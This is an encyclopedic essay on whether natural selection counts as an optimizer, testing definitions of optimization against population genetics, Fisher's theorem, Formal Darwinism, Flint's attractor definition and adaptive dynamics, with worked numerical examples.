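# Is natural selection an optimizer? Evolution as a test of definitions of optimization, goals and agency

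## Natural selection and the question of what counts as an optimizer

Natural selection is the change in a population's make-up that happens because some inherited variants reproduce more than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace published the idea jointly in 1858, and Darwin developed it at length the following year in *On the Origin of Species*. It let biologists explain structures, above all the vertebrate eye, that had seemed to require a designer. In Darwin's account, a light-sensitive patch can become an eye through many small improvements, without anyone planning it.

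Loosely speaking, an optimizer is something that moves things towards states that score well by some measure. One example is a program that an engineer runs to find the wing shape with the least drag. The program contains the measure as a few lines of code and tests shapes against it. Natural selection also produced wings, but nobody wrote down a measure for it, and it is far from clear that anything in nature does the testing. People therefore disagree about whether selection is an optimizer. The disagreement matters in AI safety, where researchers draw conclusions about the training of AI systems by comparing it with evolution.

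### The recipe

Any population would grow without limit if nothing checked it, but food runs short, nest sites fill up, predators and disease kill the young, and only some of the animals that could breed do. Darwin's example was a population of wolves in which some have longer legs. The long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey, starve less often and leave more cubs. The cubs inherit the long legs, and after enough generations most wolves have them.

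The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced this to three principles, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* quotes his 1978 version of them. Individuals within a species vary. The variation is heritable, meaning that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or some generations later.

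The principles work better as a guide than as a definition, and some populations fit them only in part. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that if two variants leave the same number of offspring on average, but one breeds twice as fast, the faster one will spread. Conversely, a population can satisfy all three principles without changing. When organisms with two different versions of a gene do better than organisms with two identical ones, selection keeps both versions at a stable frequency. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol, found a subtler gap. The parents with many offspring may not be the parents whose offspring resemble them, in which case the trait need not spread. He fixes this by requiring that parents with more offspring also tend to have offspring with more of the trait.

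The term "natural selection" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses. In the "focused" sense, natural selection is only the difference in reproduction, one component of a model that handles inheritance and mutation separately. In the "capacious" sense, it is the whole cycle of variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. The capacious sense is the one to test for optimization, because a difference in reproduction without inheritance has no lasting effect on later generations and so could hardly produce an organ like the eye.

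### A variant with a ten per cent advantage

The arithmetic of selection is simple enough to do by hand. Fitness is the expected number of offspring that a variant leaves, relative to others in the same conditions. Take a population of asexual organisms that come in two variants, A and a, with fitnesses w_A and w_a, and let p be the share of the population that carries A. The mean fitness is the average over everyone, p × w_A + (1 − p) × w_a. LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* derives the share of A in the next generation, p′, as

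p′ = p × w_A / (mean fitness)

A variant becomes more common, in other words, whenever its fitness exceeds the current average.

Suppose A has a 10% advantage, so that w_A is 1.1 and w_a is 1, and 1% of the population carries it. Mean fitness is then 1.001, and after one generation the share of A is 0.01 × 1.1 / 1.001, or about 1.1%, a gain of about 0.1 percentage points. At a share of 50%, the same advantage yields a gain of 2.4 points, because there are many carriers to multiply and still many non-carriers to displace.

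The pattern is easier to see in odds. The odds of A are p / (1 − p), the number of carriers for each non-carrier, and selection multiplies them by w_A / w_a, here 1.1, in every generation. To go from 1% to 99%, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The number of generations is the logarithm of 9,801 divided by the logarithm of 1.1, which is 96.4, so A passes 99% in the 97th generation. It takes about 25 generations to reach 10% and about 49 to pass 50%. Each step depends only on the present shares and fitnesses, not on where the population will end up.

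Only the ratio of the fitnesses matters, so doubling both leaves p′ unchanged, and a variant can spread through a shrinking population. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with a monkey immunodeficiency virus that carried an HIV gene. Twelve weeks after infection, researchers gave the animal an antiretroviral drug, and the amount of virus in its blood began to fall. Then a resistance mutation appeared. It was undetectable in week 13, was present in about 65% of the virus population by week 16, and had entirely replaced the original type by week 20. If the mutation began as a single copy among 150,000 viruses just after treatment started, and a viral generation lasts a day, the odds formula implies that resistant viruses left about 1.56 times as many descendants per generation as the others.

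These calculations describe the simplest case of selection, in which the environment is fixed and fitnesses do not depend on how common each variant is. Mean fitness then climbs steadily (from 1.001 to just under 1.1 in the example), but whether selection maximises anything in general is a separate and harder question. In a Big Biology podcast interview, *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, Okasha complained that many people who know a little evolutionary theory take this case to be typical, when its assumptions almost never hold in the real world.

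### Chance and mutation

The equation also treats every carrier as if it left exactly its expected number of offspring. Real organisms can leave more or fewer by chance, as when a fast wolf drowns. Biologists call the resulting random change in frequencies drift. They usually model it by treating the next generation's gene copies as a random sample from the present pool, after adjusting the pool's frequencies for differences in fitness.

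Drift matters more when a population passes on fewer gene copies. In the worked example, selection raises A's share by 2.4 points in a generation when that share is 50%. If the population passes on only 100 gene copies, the sampling error has a standard deviation of about 5 points, and A's share will fall in more than a quarter of generations at that stage. With a million copies, the standard deviation is 0.05 points, so the change in A's share is almost entirely due to selection.

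Mutation supplies the variants, and population geneticists give it a separate parameter. The fitness terms in the equation can only change the proportions of variants that already exist. If p is zero, p′ is zero too, however useful A would have been. A new mutation also begins as one copy, when chance has its greatest effect. Lecture notes from ICTS, a research centre in India, give an equation for the probability that such a copy eventually dies out. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent chance events) with a mean of 1.1, which represents a 10% advantage, the probability is about 82%. Most of the mutations that die out do so within a few generations.

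The variants that survive can go almost unnoticed for a long time. Barton (2016) works through the example of a variant with a 1% advantage that starts at a frequency of one in 100,000. It takes over 1,100 generations to become reasonably common, then crosses the middle range of frequencies in roughly a hundred generations.

### What the word "evolution" can refer to

People who argue about whether "evolution" optimizes often mean different things by the word. They may mean the process of selection within a population, or a product of that process, such as a wolf or its eye. They may also mean the whole biosphere, or a single lineage of ancestors and descendants, which is shaped by mutation, drift and changes in climate as well as selection.

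These have different properties. A wolf chasing a deer has a brain that tracks where the deer is, but this doesn't imply that the process that shaped wolves tracks anything. Similarly, what is true of one population need not be true of the biosphere. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *An Alien God* that there are as many "evolutions" as reproducing populations. Selection among foxes makes those that are better at catching rabbits more common, while selection among rabbits makes those that are better at evading foxes more common. Anyone assessing whether the biosphere as a whole is an optimizer would have to find a single direction in both processes.

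In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Okasha distinguishes two ways in which biologists describe evolution in the language of goals, interests and strategies. Type 1 thinking applies that language to the products of evolution, treating an organism as if it were an agent pursuing survival or reproduction and its traits as its strategies. Wilson's review of the book gives the example of a cactus, whose spines are its strategy against the animals that eat it. Type 2 thinking applies the language to the process and treats selection itself as the agent. Darwin did this when he wrote of selection "daily and hourly scrutinizing" the world for variations to keep or discard, although he added that he meant it as a metaphor. Okasha thinks type 1 is often useful and type 2 mostly misleading. Veit notes in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021) that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended type 2.

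Whether natural selection is an optimizer is a question about the process. How well an eye works is relevant evidence, because the process produced the eye, but the goals of the animal that sees with it are not. The question is also weaker than Okasha's. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, treats an agent as a special kind of optimization process, one that is in some sense "trying", so on its usage selection could be an optimizer without being an agent.

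### Four definitions and a test case

Most of the proposed definitions belong to one of four families. The clearest attractor definition is in Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization*, which defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states to a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. On a search-based definition, an optimizer is a system that searches through options for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a system qualifies if treating it as having beliefs, desires and the rationality to act on them helps an observer predict its behaviour. On a causal definition, a system qualifies if it would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects.

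Natural selection is usually compared with gradient descent, the standard method for training AI models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Its developers choose a formula that measures how far its output is from what they want. Gradient descent computes the direction of adjustment that would most reduce that error, moves all the parameters a small step that way, and repeats. Selection has no obvious counterpart to the written objective or the calculated direction, but in both cases small changes accumulate into something that works.

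Natural selection is a good test case because almost everyone agrees about what it has produced, and it works very differently from an engineer. A definition that excludes selection concerns internal machinery more than results, and anyone who adopts it needs another name for the process that built the eye. A definition can also be too broad. A rock that rolls to the bottom of a valley from almost anywhere on the slopes, and rolls back when someone nudges it, also has an attractor. *Defining optimization* discusses such cases as "boring optimization", along with an even more trivial case in which someone declares the exact path a system followed to be its target. If selection qualifies only on terms that also admit the rock, the definition doesn't capture what people found remarkable about wings and eyes.

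None of this refutes a definition by itself, since people define terms for a purpose. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a trained model contains a planner may accept a definition that excludes natural selection, but she cannot then cite evolution as an example of an optimizer that produced other optimizers. This problem arises with the best-known search-based definition, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), where they counted evolution as a case of optimization. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes referred to as "optimisers"* uses the same definition, word for word, and argues that evolution does not meet it.

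## Does natural selection maximise anything?

Most definitions would count natural selection as an optimizer only if it pushed something in a consistent direction, and the usual candidate is fitness. Ecology textbooks commonly state that selection maximises fitness. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016) quotes three that do, and reports that most population geneticists doubt whether anyone can justify the claim.

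Population geneticists and ecologists often mean different things by fitness maximisation. Population geneticists usually ask about a population's mean fitness, while ecologists ask whether each organism does as well as it could. Either question can be about the equilibrium a population reaches or the direction in which it changes before then. That makes four possible claims, and Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, argues that none of them entails any of the others. For example, a population's mean fitness could rise steadily but stop below the maximum.

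### The case in which mean fitness always rises

Take an asexual population in which each variant has a constant fitness, whatever the others are doing. As before, a variant with share p and fitness w has a share of p × w / W in the next generation, where W is the mean fitness. The new mean fitness is therefore the sum of p × w² / W over all variants. Subtracting the old mean gives

change in W = (average of w² − W²) / W = variance in fitness / W

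A variance is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and mean fitness therefore never falls. With two variants at 50% each and fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0, the mean is 1.05 and the variance is 0.0025. Dividing the variance by the mean gives a rise of about 0.0024 in one generation. Mean fitness stops rising only when the variance reaches zero. If chance plays no part, that happens when the fittest variant present at the start has displaced the rest.

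A similar result holds for sexual organisms. Birch explains that their mean fitness rises until it reaches a maximum if a single gene determines fitness, they mate at random, fitnesses are constant and selection works only through differences in survival. But individuals may still have less than the highest possible fitness at that point. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects a person against malaria, while two copies cause sickle-cell anaemia. Suppose, for illustration, that fitness is 0.9 for people with no copy, 1 for people with one copy and 0 for people with two. Selection takes the gene to a frequency of about 9%, where mean fitness is 0.909, the highest value that random mating allows. Only about 17% of newborns then have the fittest combination, and mean fitness cannot rise further because people with one copy also have children with no copies or two.

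In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the best-known picture of this process, the adaptive landscape. Each position on the landscape is a possible genetic make-up of a population, and the height there is the population's mean fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill to the nearest peak, which may be low and separated from a higher peak by a valley of less fit populations.

In some models, evolution does reach the highest fitness peak. Menezes and Kabamba, in *Efficient Search and Responsiveness Trade-offs in a Markov Chain Model of Evolution* (2016), represent evolution as a chain of single organisms. Each organism produces one offspring, and either the parent or the offspring survives, with odds that depend on the ratio of their fitnesses. Because the less fit one sometimes survives, the chain can cross valleys of low fitness, and in the long run it spends more time on fitter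 genotypes. They describe this as global maximisation of fitness. They also acknowledge that a model with a population of one cannot represent fitness that depends on how common an organism's type is.

### How selection can lower mean fitness

That dependence is widespread in nature, and the result does not hold under it. The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. In the evolutionary version, organisms inherit a strategy, meet at random and leave offspring in proportion to their points. Biologists model this with the replicator dynamics, equations in which a strategy's share grows whenever its payoff exceeds the population's average.

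Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator scores 3x on average and a defector scores 1 + 4x, so defectors are ahead by 1 + x whatever the mix, and they spread until they have taken over. Mean fitness is 1 + 3x − x², which falls continuously as defectors spread, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. If the points are numbers of offspring in separate generations and 1% of the population defects at the start, defectors are in the majority after nine generations. After twelve they make up 97%, and selection alone has reduced mean fitness from 2.99 to 1.09.

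The end point is still a maximum in one sense. Each defector is doing as well as it can given what the others do, because a lone cooperator among defectors would score nothing. Game theorists call such a state a Nash equilibrium, and here it gives the population its lowest possible mean fitness. Conversely, *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* (Okasha and Paternotte, 2014) points out that in some coordination games, the equilibrium with the highest mean fitness leaves one type of organism worse off than it would be at another equilibrium.

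Mean fitness can also fall when every genotype has a constant fitness, if several genes interact. The standard citation is a 1964 paper on two-gene models by the statistician P. A. P. Moran. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) lists Moran's three results: mean fitness does not depend on the frequencies of the gene versions alone, populations generally come to rest at points that are not peaks or other level places in mean fitness, and mean fitness may drop from one generation to the next.

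A simplified case, with one copy of each gene per organism, shows how this works. Gene versions A and B work well together, as do a and b, but mixed pairs work badly: AB has a fitness of 1.1, ab 1.0, and Ab and aB 0.5. If half the population starts as AB and half as ab, mean fitness is 1.05. Selection raises the shares of A and B from 50% to 52.4%. The survivors then mate at random, and if the two genes are inherited independently, about a quarter of the offspring receive a mixed pair. Mean fitness drops to about 0.92, although selection has made the better versions of both genes more common. This can happen because selection depends on the fitness of a gene version's present carriers, whose offspring may inherit it in a worse combination.

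The example also undermines the landscape itself, because the same allele frequencies can give different heights, meaning different values of mean fitness. With A and B both at 50%, mean fitness is 1.05 if the population contains only AB and ab, but 0.775 if all four combinations are equally common.

A population may therefore settle on a slope or in a valley of Wright's landscape, which is a more basic problem for his picture than populations getting stuck on low peaks. Birch cites work from 1967 in which frequency-dependent selection produces a stable equilibrium at a minimum of fitness, and more recent models in which a population at such a minimum splits into diverging types.

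### The Price equation

The American scientist George Price published an equation in 1970 that applies equally to the favourable case and the failures. Let z be any measurable trait. Then

W × (change in average z) = Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)

Here w is the number of offspring an individual leaves and W is the average of w. The first term on the right is the covariance between offspring number and the trait, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. In the second term, d is the difference between a parent's trait and the average trait of its offspring, and E(w × d) is the average of w × d over all parents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, biologists commonly interpret the covariance as selection and the second term as inheritance.

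Suppose that two self-fertilising plants are 80 and 90 centimetres tall and leave one and three seedlings respectively, and that each seedling grows 1 centimetre shorter than its parent. W, the average number of seedlings, is 2, the covariance between height and number of seedlings is 5, and the second term is −2. The average height therefore rises by (5 − 2) / 2, or 1.5 centimetres, from 85 to 86.5.

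If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance of fitness with fitness is just its variance. The first term, divided by W, is then what drove mean fitness upwards in the simplest case. The second term measures how much offspring differ in fitness from their parents. It was zero in the simplest case but is negative in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When half the population cooperates, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring and defectors 3, for a mean of 2.25. The variance term alone would raise the mean by 0.25. But cooperators make up only a third of the next generation, so everyone meets more defectors and both types do worse than their parents did. This contributes −0.61, so mean fitness falls to 1.89.

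Price's equation holds for any population by algebra alone, so it cannot show that selection maximises anything. It can be used to locate what prevents maximisation, which is always in the second term, the one that covers changes in transmission from parents to offspring.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics along with Wright, believed he had proved something stronger. In 1930 he stated his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which says that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. He compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Nearly everyone thought he was claiming that mean fitness always rises, and Wright cited the theorem in support of his landscape.

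Fisher rejected this reading. *Fisher's Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Frank and Slatkin, 1992) recounts his 30-year quarrel with Wright, during which he repeatedly objected to the landscape. He argued that selection acts on individuals and is not governed by the average condition of the species. He pointed out that if mean fitness is a species' growth rate, it has to stay close to zero over time, because otherwise the species would overrun the world or die out. By 1941 he had constructed his own example of a population whose mean fitness falls.

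Price resolved the puzzle in 1972, and Warren Ewens brought his reading into mainstream population genetics in 1989. On this reading the theorem concerns only one part of the change in mean fitness. Consider organisms with two copies of a gene. Fisher approximated the fitness of each genotype as the sum of two numbers, one for each copy, which he chose to make the squared errors across the population as small as possible. He called these numbers the average effects of the gene versions. The theorem holds them at their present values and allows only the frequencies to change. The resulting change in mean fitness is

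partial change = additive genetic variance in fitness / W

where the additive genetic variance is the variance of those sums. This is exactly true and never negative. In the asexual Prisoner's Dilemma the average effects are simply the fitnesses of the two strategies, so halfway through the takeover the partial change is +0.25, in a generation in which mean fitness actually falls by 0.36.

Fisher attributed the rest of the change to the environment, which he defined broadly enough to include the frequencies of other genes. Frank and Slatkin defend this division with an example from birds. In many populations, clutch size varies heritably and birds that lay more eggs usually leave more offspring, yet clutches do not get larger. One explanation is that more aggressive birds win larger territories and can raise more young. Selection makes aggression more common, which on its own would raise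 the average clutch size. But the amount of land stays the same, so when all the birds become more aggressive, their territories are no larger on average. The selection term is positive in each generation, and the environmental term cancels it.

Price found the theorem disappointing because its standard of fitness shifts as the population changes, which is how fitness can always be increasing and yet stay about the same. He would have preferred a theorem about fitness by some fixed standard. His complaint bears on whether selection is an optimizer, because an engineer improving a wing measures drag the same way as the wing changes, while the partial change is measured by a standard that is replaced in the next generation.

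Birch argues that the partial change doesn't even isolate what selection does, because selection often alters the average effects by altering the frequencies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, selection fills the population with defectors. Samir Okasha suggested in 2008 that the theorem describes selection acting in a constant environment, in Fisher's broad sense of "environment". Birch replies that where genes interact or fitness depends on frequency, selection cannot act without changing that environment, so the claim amounts to saying that mean fitness rises when nothing prevents it. Birch's argument seems right, and it makes the theorem of little use for identifying an objective of selection.

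The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner thinks such criticism misses the point of the theorem. In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (2019), a reply to Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, he argues that the theorem is important because it shows which entity biologists should treat as an agent, the individual organism, and what goal they should give it. A biologist who wants to calculate the best clutch size has to know for whom it would be best, but she can do the calculation without believing that any real bird has reached the optimum. This is a good defence of a method for studying the products of selection, but it gives no reason to think that selection steers populations towards the optimum.

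### Organisms as if maximising

Even if natural selection does not maximise mean fitness, it might maximise the fitness of individuals. Behavioural ecologists routinely ask what an animal would do if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, and their predictions are often good. Alan Grafen, a biologist at Oxford, started what he calls the Formal Darwinism project to give this practice a mathematical basis. He wants to link the equations for gene frequencies to the mathematics that economists use for rational choice. In *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), he insists that the biologist's idea of fitness maximisation is not one of the usual concepts for describing how a system moves, such as a gradient or a Lyapunov function (a quantity that changes in only one direction as the system runs).

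He takes the optimization programme from economics. It consists of a set of available strategies and a quantity, called the maximand, that each strategy yields some amount of. An organism solves the programme if no available strategy would yield more than the one it uses. For the genetics, he uses the Price equation and defines two conditions. There is "scope for selection" if some possible gene would change in frequency, and "potential for positive selection" if some available strategy would spread if it were present.

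Grafen then proves four links between the two sides. If every organism has an optimal strategy, there is neither scope nor potential for selection. If all are suboptimal to the same degree, there is potential but no scope. If some organisms do better than others, there is scope, and every gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with the maximand. Finally, if there is neither scope nor potential, every organism behaves optimally. His 2002 paper, *A first formal link between the price equation and an optimization program*, described the links as a "secure logical foundation" for the principle that selection leads organisms to act as if maximising their fitness.

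The 2002 proofs assume, among other things, that there is no mutation, that all organisms face the same challenges, and that no organism's fitness depends on what others do. In 2006 Grafen extended them to organisms that affect one another, provided that the quantity maximised is inclusive fitness. The biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced it in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. An organism's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it produces without others' help, plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. If a bird gives up one chick of its own so that a full sister can raise three more, its inclusive fitness changes by −1 + 3 × ½, a gain of half a chick. Without social interaction, inclusive fitness is just the organism's own reproduction, so it is the best general candidate for a quantity that individuals act as if they were maximising.

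### Objections to Formal Darwinism, and Grafen's replies

The critics accept the proofs but object that a population without scope or potential for selection is not the same as a population at equilibrium. Ecologists need a connection between optimal behaviour and the states in which populations settle.

Birch shows that either condition can occur without the other. In the sickle-cell case, gene frequencies are stable while most people lack the fittest combination. Under Grafen's definitions there is still scope for selection, because a gene that gave malaria resistance without causing anaemia would spread if it existed. Conversely, if everyone in a population carries one copy of each of two gene versions, and that combination is the fittest, then everyone is optimal and there is neither scope nor potential for selection. But after one round of random mating, half the offspring have other,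 less fit combinations.

The links that deal with change don't help here either, because they remain true even when one gene after another spreads without bringing organisms any closer to an optimum. This happens in evolutionary versions of rock-paper-scissors, where each type replaces the last in a repeating cycle.

Okasha and Paternotte, who are broadly sympathetic to the project, make the same point from the ecologist's point of view. An ecologist who expects animals to be well designed assumes that enough variation is available and that the genetic system will not block the best type from taking over. Grafen's links would hold even if both assumptions were regularly false, so the links cannot justify them. Okasha and Paternotte suggest using the links instead as conditions that any good definition of fitness has to satisfy.

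Frequency dependence is a further difficulty. Sarkar argues in *Formal Darwinism* (2014) that frequency-dependent selection typically does not maximise mean fitness, and that it is implausible that it maximises any closely related quantity. Gardner and John Welch had proposed avoiding the problem in 2011 by treating the current mix of strategies as part of the environment that all organisms share. One can then always define a best strategy, but it may no longer be the best a generation later.

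Grafen has conceded much of this. He raised the heterozygote cases himself and, in a passage Birch quotes, allows that they may "call into question the meaning and value of the links". But he regards them as exceptional and maintains that there is "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximisation". Okasha and Paternotte ask on what basis he calls them exceptional, since interactions between genes are common. In his response to the commentaries on *The formal darwinism project in outline*, Grafen admitted some overselling and left open whether an optimization programme is the right way to represent design. He had also written in 2008 that the links do not show when a population can be expected to reach optimality, which would take further assumptions about how populations change.

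One such set of assumptions comes from Peter Hammerstein, who in 1996 compared an evolving population to a streetcar. The population makes temporary stops that depend on genetic detail, such as the sickle-cell equilibrium. Eventually a mutation overcomes the genetic constraint and the population moves on, until it reaches a final stop where each organism's strategy is the best reply to the others' strategies. This is probably the best theoretical case for expecting individuals to end up near an optimum, but it assumes that the right mutations occur and that the environment stays the same until they do, and a theorem could not establish either assumption.

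### Looking for the evidence in particular traits

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha concludes that no theoretical argument justifies the claim that selection maximises fitness. Adaptationism, the view that selection has made organisms' traits close to optimal, must therefore rest on "empirical rather than theoretical grounds" (quoted by Wilson). Orzack argues more bluntly in *A commentary on "The Formal Darwinism Project"* (2014) that Grafen's approach could never give a meaningful expectation of how common optimal traits are in nature.

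There is good evidence that selection has produced some traits that come close to maximising fitness among the feasible alternatives. Birch accepts this, and proposes using the sceptical argument to infer past conditions. If fitness reaches a maximum only under special conditions, then a trait that comes close to maximising it is a sign that those conditions once held. Biologists could work out which mating systems, mutation rates and social interactions would have allowed a given trait to reach its optimum, then test whether the ancestors of the organisms that have it lived under them.

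Any claim that selection optimizes something must therefore state the conditions under which it does. With constant fitnesses and no complicating interactions between genes, mean fitness behaves like a score that selection raises, even though nothing in the population need represent it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, selection drives mean fitness to its lowest value.

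## Natural selection as a system with attractors

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selection reliably lowers mean fitness. Defectors take over from any mix that contains at least one of them, even if someone adds more cooperators halfway through. Attractor-based definitions of optimization require only this kind of reliability, whether or not anything improves.

### Flint's definition

Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* starts from a configuration space, which is all the ways the parts of a physical system could be arranged. Some of these configurations form the basin of attraction, and a much smaller set forms the target. An optimizing system tends to move from anywhere in the basin into the target, despite disturbances.

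One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414. A satellite in orbit doesn't qualify, because a push puts it into a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one.

A review published with the essay objects that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a system knocked to another point in its basin is simply starting again from there. This is correct, but disturbing a system is still a good way to find where its basin ends.

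Flint applies the definition to a whole system, including whatever does the optimizing. When a house is being built, for example, the system includes both the builders and the bricks. The definition is unusually easy to apply to natural selection because it doesn't require identifying an optimizer within the system.

Flint also proposes three ways to measure an optimizing system:

- **Robustness** is the number of ways in which one can disturb the system, and how severely, without changing where it ends up. A ball rolling into a valley is an optimizing system, but a fence will stop it. If a robot is there to lift the ball over the fence, the system is more robust.
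- **Duality** is the extent to which one part of the system does the optimizing while another part undergoes it. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic.
- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different place.

Flint considers natural selection when he discusses a tree in a sealed plot of fertile ground. The tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and it keeps growing if someone cuts off a branch. Flint rejects the idea that natural selection does the optimizing here. Selection may explain how such a tree came to exist, but it does not drive this tree's growth, and no part of the plot corresponds to selection. He concludes that a tree has no separate engine of optimization.

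He also calls life on Earth an optimizing system, and defines an existential catastrophe as that system leaving its basin. He doesn't specify the system's target or apply his definition of an optimizing system to a population under selection. The applications below therefore go beyond his essay, and their results depend heavily on what one takes the target to be.

### A fitness peak as the target

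The most favourable case is a population in a fixed environment where one variant, A, has a constant 10% advantage. For simplicity, let the configurations be the possible shares of A. The basin is every share above zero, and the target is every share above 99%. If a flood happens to kill mostly carriers of A and cuts their share from 90% to 10%, selection brings it back to 90% in about 46 generations. The population leaves the basin only if it loses every carrier, and the loss is temporary if mutation keeps producing A.

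This is only a tendency, because a population that starts with a single copy of A will usually lose it by chance. Flint's definition sets no minimum probability, but it seems reasonable to start the basin at the number of copies where A is likely to survive.

A population on an adaptive landscape with several peaks can also qualify under Flint's definition, which allows a target set to have several members and a disturbance to change which one the system reaches, as with a ball in a valley that has more than one low point. The resting points in Moran's two-gene models can still be attractors, but they are usually not peaks, so it would be wrong to describe the target as high mean fitness.

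Selection falls between the ball and the robot on Flint's three measures. It is more robust than the ball because a population can evolve past an obstacle, as the virus in the macaque did when it became resistant to the drug. A virus population without heritable variation could not have done this.

Natural selection has little duality, because the organisms that compete are also the ones being selected. A pigeon breeder and her pigeons form a much more dualistic system, since she chooses which birds mate and is not herself being bred.

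Natural selection has no stored goal to edit, so retargeting it usually takes a large change in the environment rather than a microscopic one. For example, if a public health campaign eliminated malaria from a region, selection would push the sickle-cell gene there from its stable frequency towards zero.

### Stable communities and the survival of life

One reader of Flint's essay proposed a target for natural selection as a whole. In this proposal, the configurations are all possible arrangements of matter on a planet, the basin is those that include living things, and the target is those in which the kinds and numbers of living things stay roughly constant. If a predator becomes so effective that it eats all its prey, it starves, and the remaining species settle into a new balance. The reader added that there are many such balances, so it would be wrong to say that selection "optimized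 for intelligence" when life merely settled into one where intelligence occurs.

This target is smaller than the basin, as the definition requires, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that the system can reach it without selection. A predator that has eaten all its prey will starve even if no species has any heritable variation, so the example is more about ecology than evolution.

The second problem is that "approximately stable" comes close to describing any system that has stopped changing. Flint argues that colliding billiard balls are not an optimizing system because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. But if the target is "all the balls are at rest, wherever they are", the table reaches it from almost any starting state and returns to it after any push. If a target can include every possible resting state, nearly anything that settles down is an optimizing system.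 Communities also may not settle down at all, since species that evolve in response to each other may keep changing indefinitely.

A still broader target is the survival of life in any form. Life on Earth appears robust, having lasted for billions of years through ice ages and asteroid impacts, but the definition also requires the target to be smaller than the basin. The target here is every configuration that contains living things. The basin is every configuration from which the system moves to one in the target. In practice, those are configurations that already contain living things, so the basin is no larger than the target.

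Flint uses the same reasoning to exclude a bottle cap. The AI researcher Daniel Filan had pointed out that some definitions would absurdly count a cap as an optimizer because it keeps water in a bottle. Flint replies that the system stays within a set of configurations (those with all the water inside) but doesn't move into that set from a larger one, since nothing would bring back a water molecule that got out.

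Another reader's comment shows what would be needed to pass. If the bottle had a cap that let water molecules in but not out, molecules drifting around the room would gradually collect in the bottle, and it would be an optimizing system. The equivalent for life would be a dead planet on which life starts again. Life may be able to restart, but natural selection could not cause this, because selection requires things that already reproduce.

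One could choose a narrower target, such as a planet where organisms live in every habitable place. A few surviving microbes could eventually spread across a planet, much as a seed becomes a tree. This version passes the bottle cap test, but it is a claim about growth. Selection matters only where organisms have to change to spread, for example from the sea onto land.

### When the attractor is a fitness minimum

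The attractor in the Prisoner's Dilemma is bad for the population, but each defector at least does better than a lone cooperator would. A population can also converge on a trait that is worse than every alternative.

Researchers describe such cases with adaptive dynamics, a theory in which they follow a trait through a series of small mutations and work out at each step whether a rare mutant could spread among the current residents. Stefan Geritz and colleagues set out the general conditions in 1998, and a model by Ulf Dieckmann and Michael Doebeli is a standard example.

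Suppose that members of an asexual species eat seeds, and that the size of an individual's jaws determines which seeds it can eat. Let x be jaw size in millimetres, measured from the size that suits the most common seeds. The number of individuals of size x that the seeds can support is

K(x) = 1,000 × exp(−x² / 2k²)

where k is the width of the resource distribution. Individuals compete most with others of similar size. The strength of competition between sizes x and y is exp(−(y − x)² / 2c²), where c is the width of competition. If everyone has size x, there are K(x) individuals, and a rare mutant of size y multiplies at the rate

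r × [1 − exp(−(y − x)² / 2c²) × K(x) / K(y)]

where r is the growth rate without competition. In this model the growth rate of a rare mutant serves as its fitness, and the residents have a growth rate of zero because their numbers are constant.

Let k be 2 millimetres and c be 1 millimetre, and let the population start with a jaw size of 1. Mutants with a jaw size of 0.9 increase at a rate of 2.8% of r, while mutants with a jaw size of 1.1 decline at 2.1% of r. Smaller jaws therefore spread, and the process repeats until the population's jaw size is close to zero, where seeds are most plentiful. A population that starts at −1 approaches zero from below.

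At zero, mutants of size 0.1 and −0.1 both multiply at about 0.4% of r. Mutants of size 1 and −1 multiply much faster, at 31% of r, because they have only slightly fewer seeds and much less competition. A mutant of any size other than zero would multiply, so selection has brought the population to the size with the lowest fitness.

The population then splits. Once sizes 0.1 and −0.1 have replaced the original type, a mutant of size zero would decline at about 0.4% of r, while one of size 0.2 would multiply at 1.1% of r. The two groups therefore move apart. Biologists call this evolutionary branching. (In a sexual species, mating between the groups would keep producing intermediates, so branching would also require individuals to mate mostly with others like themselves.)

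The population branches if c is less than k, meaning that competition is narrower than the resource distribution, because a mutant can then grow in a population at zero. If c is greater than k, the mutant declines. With c at 3 millimetres, for example, a mutant of size 1 would decline at about 7% of r, and the population would remain at zero, where its fitness is at a maximum.

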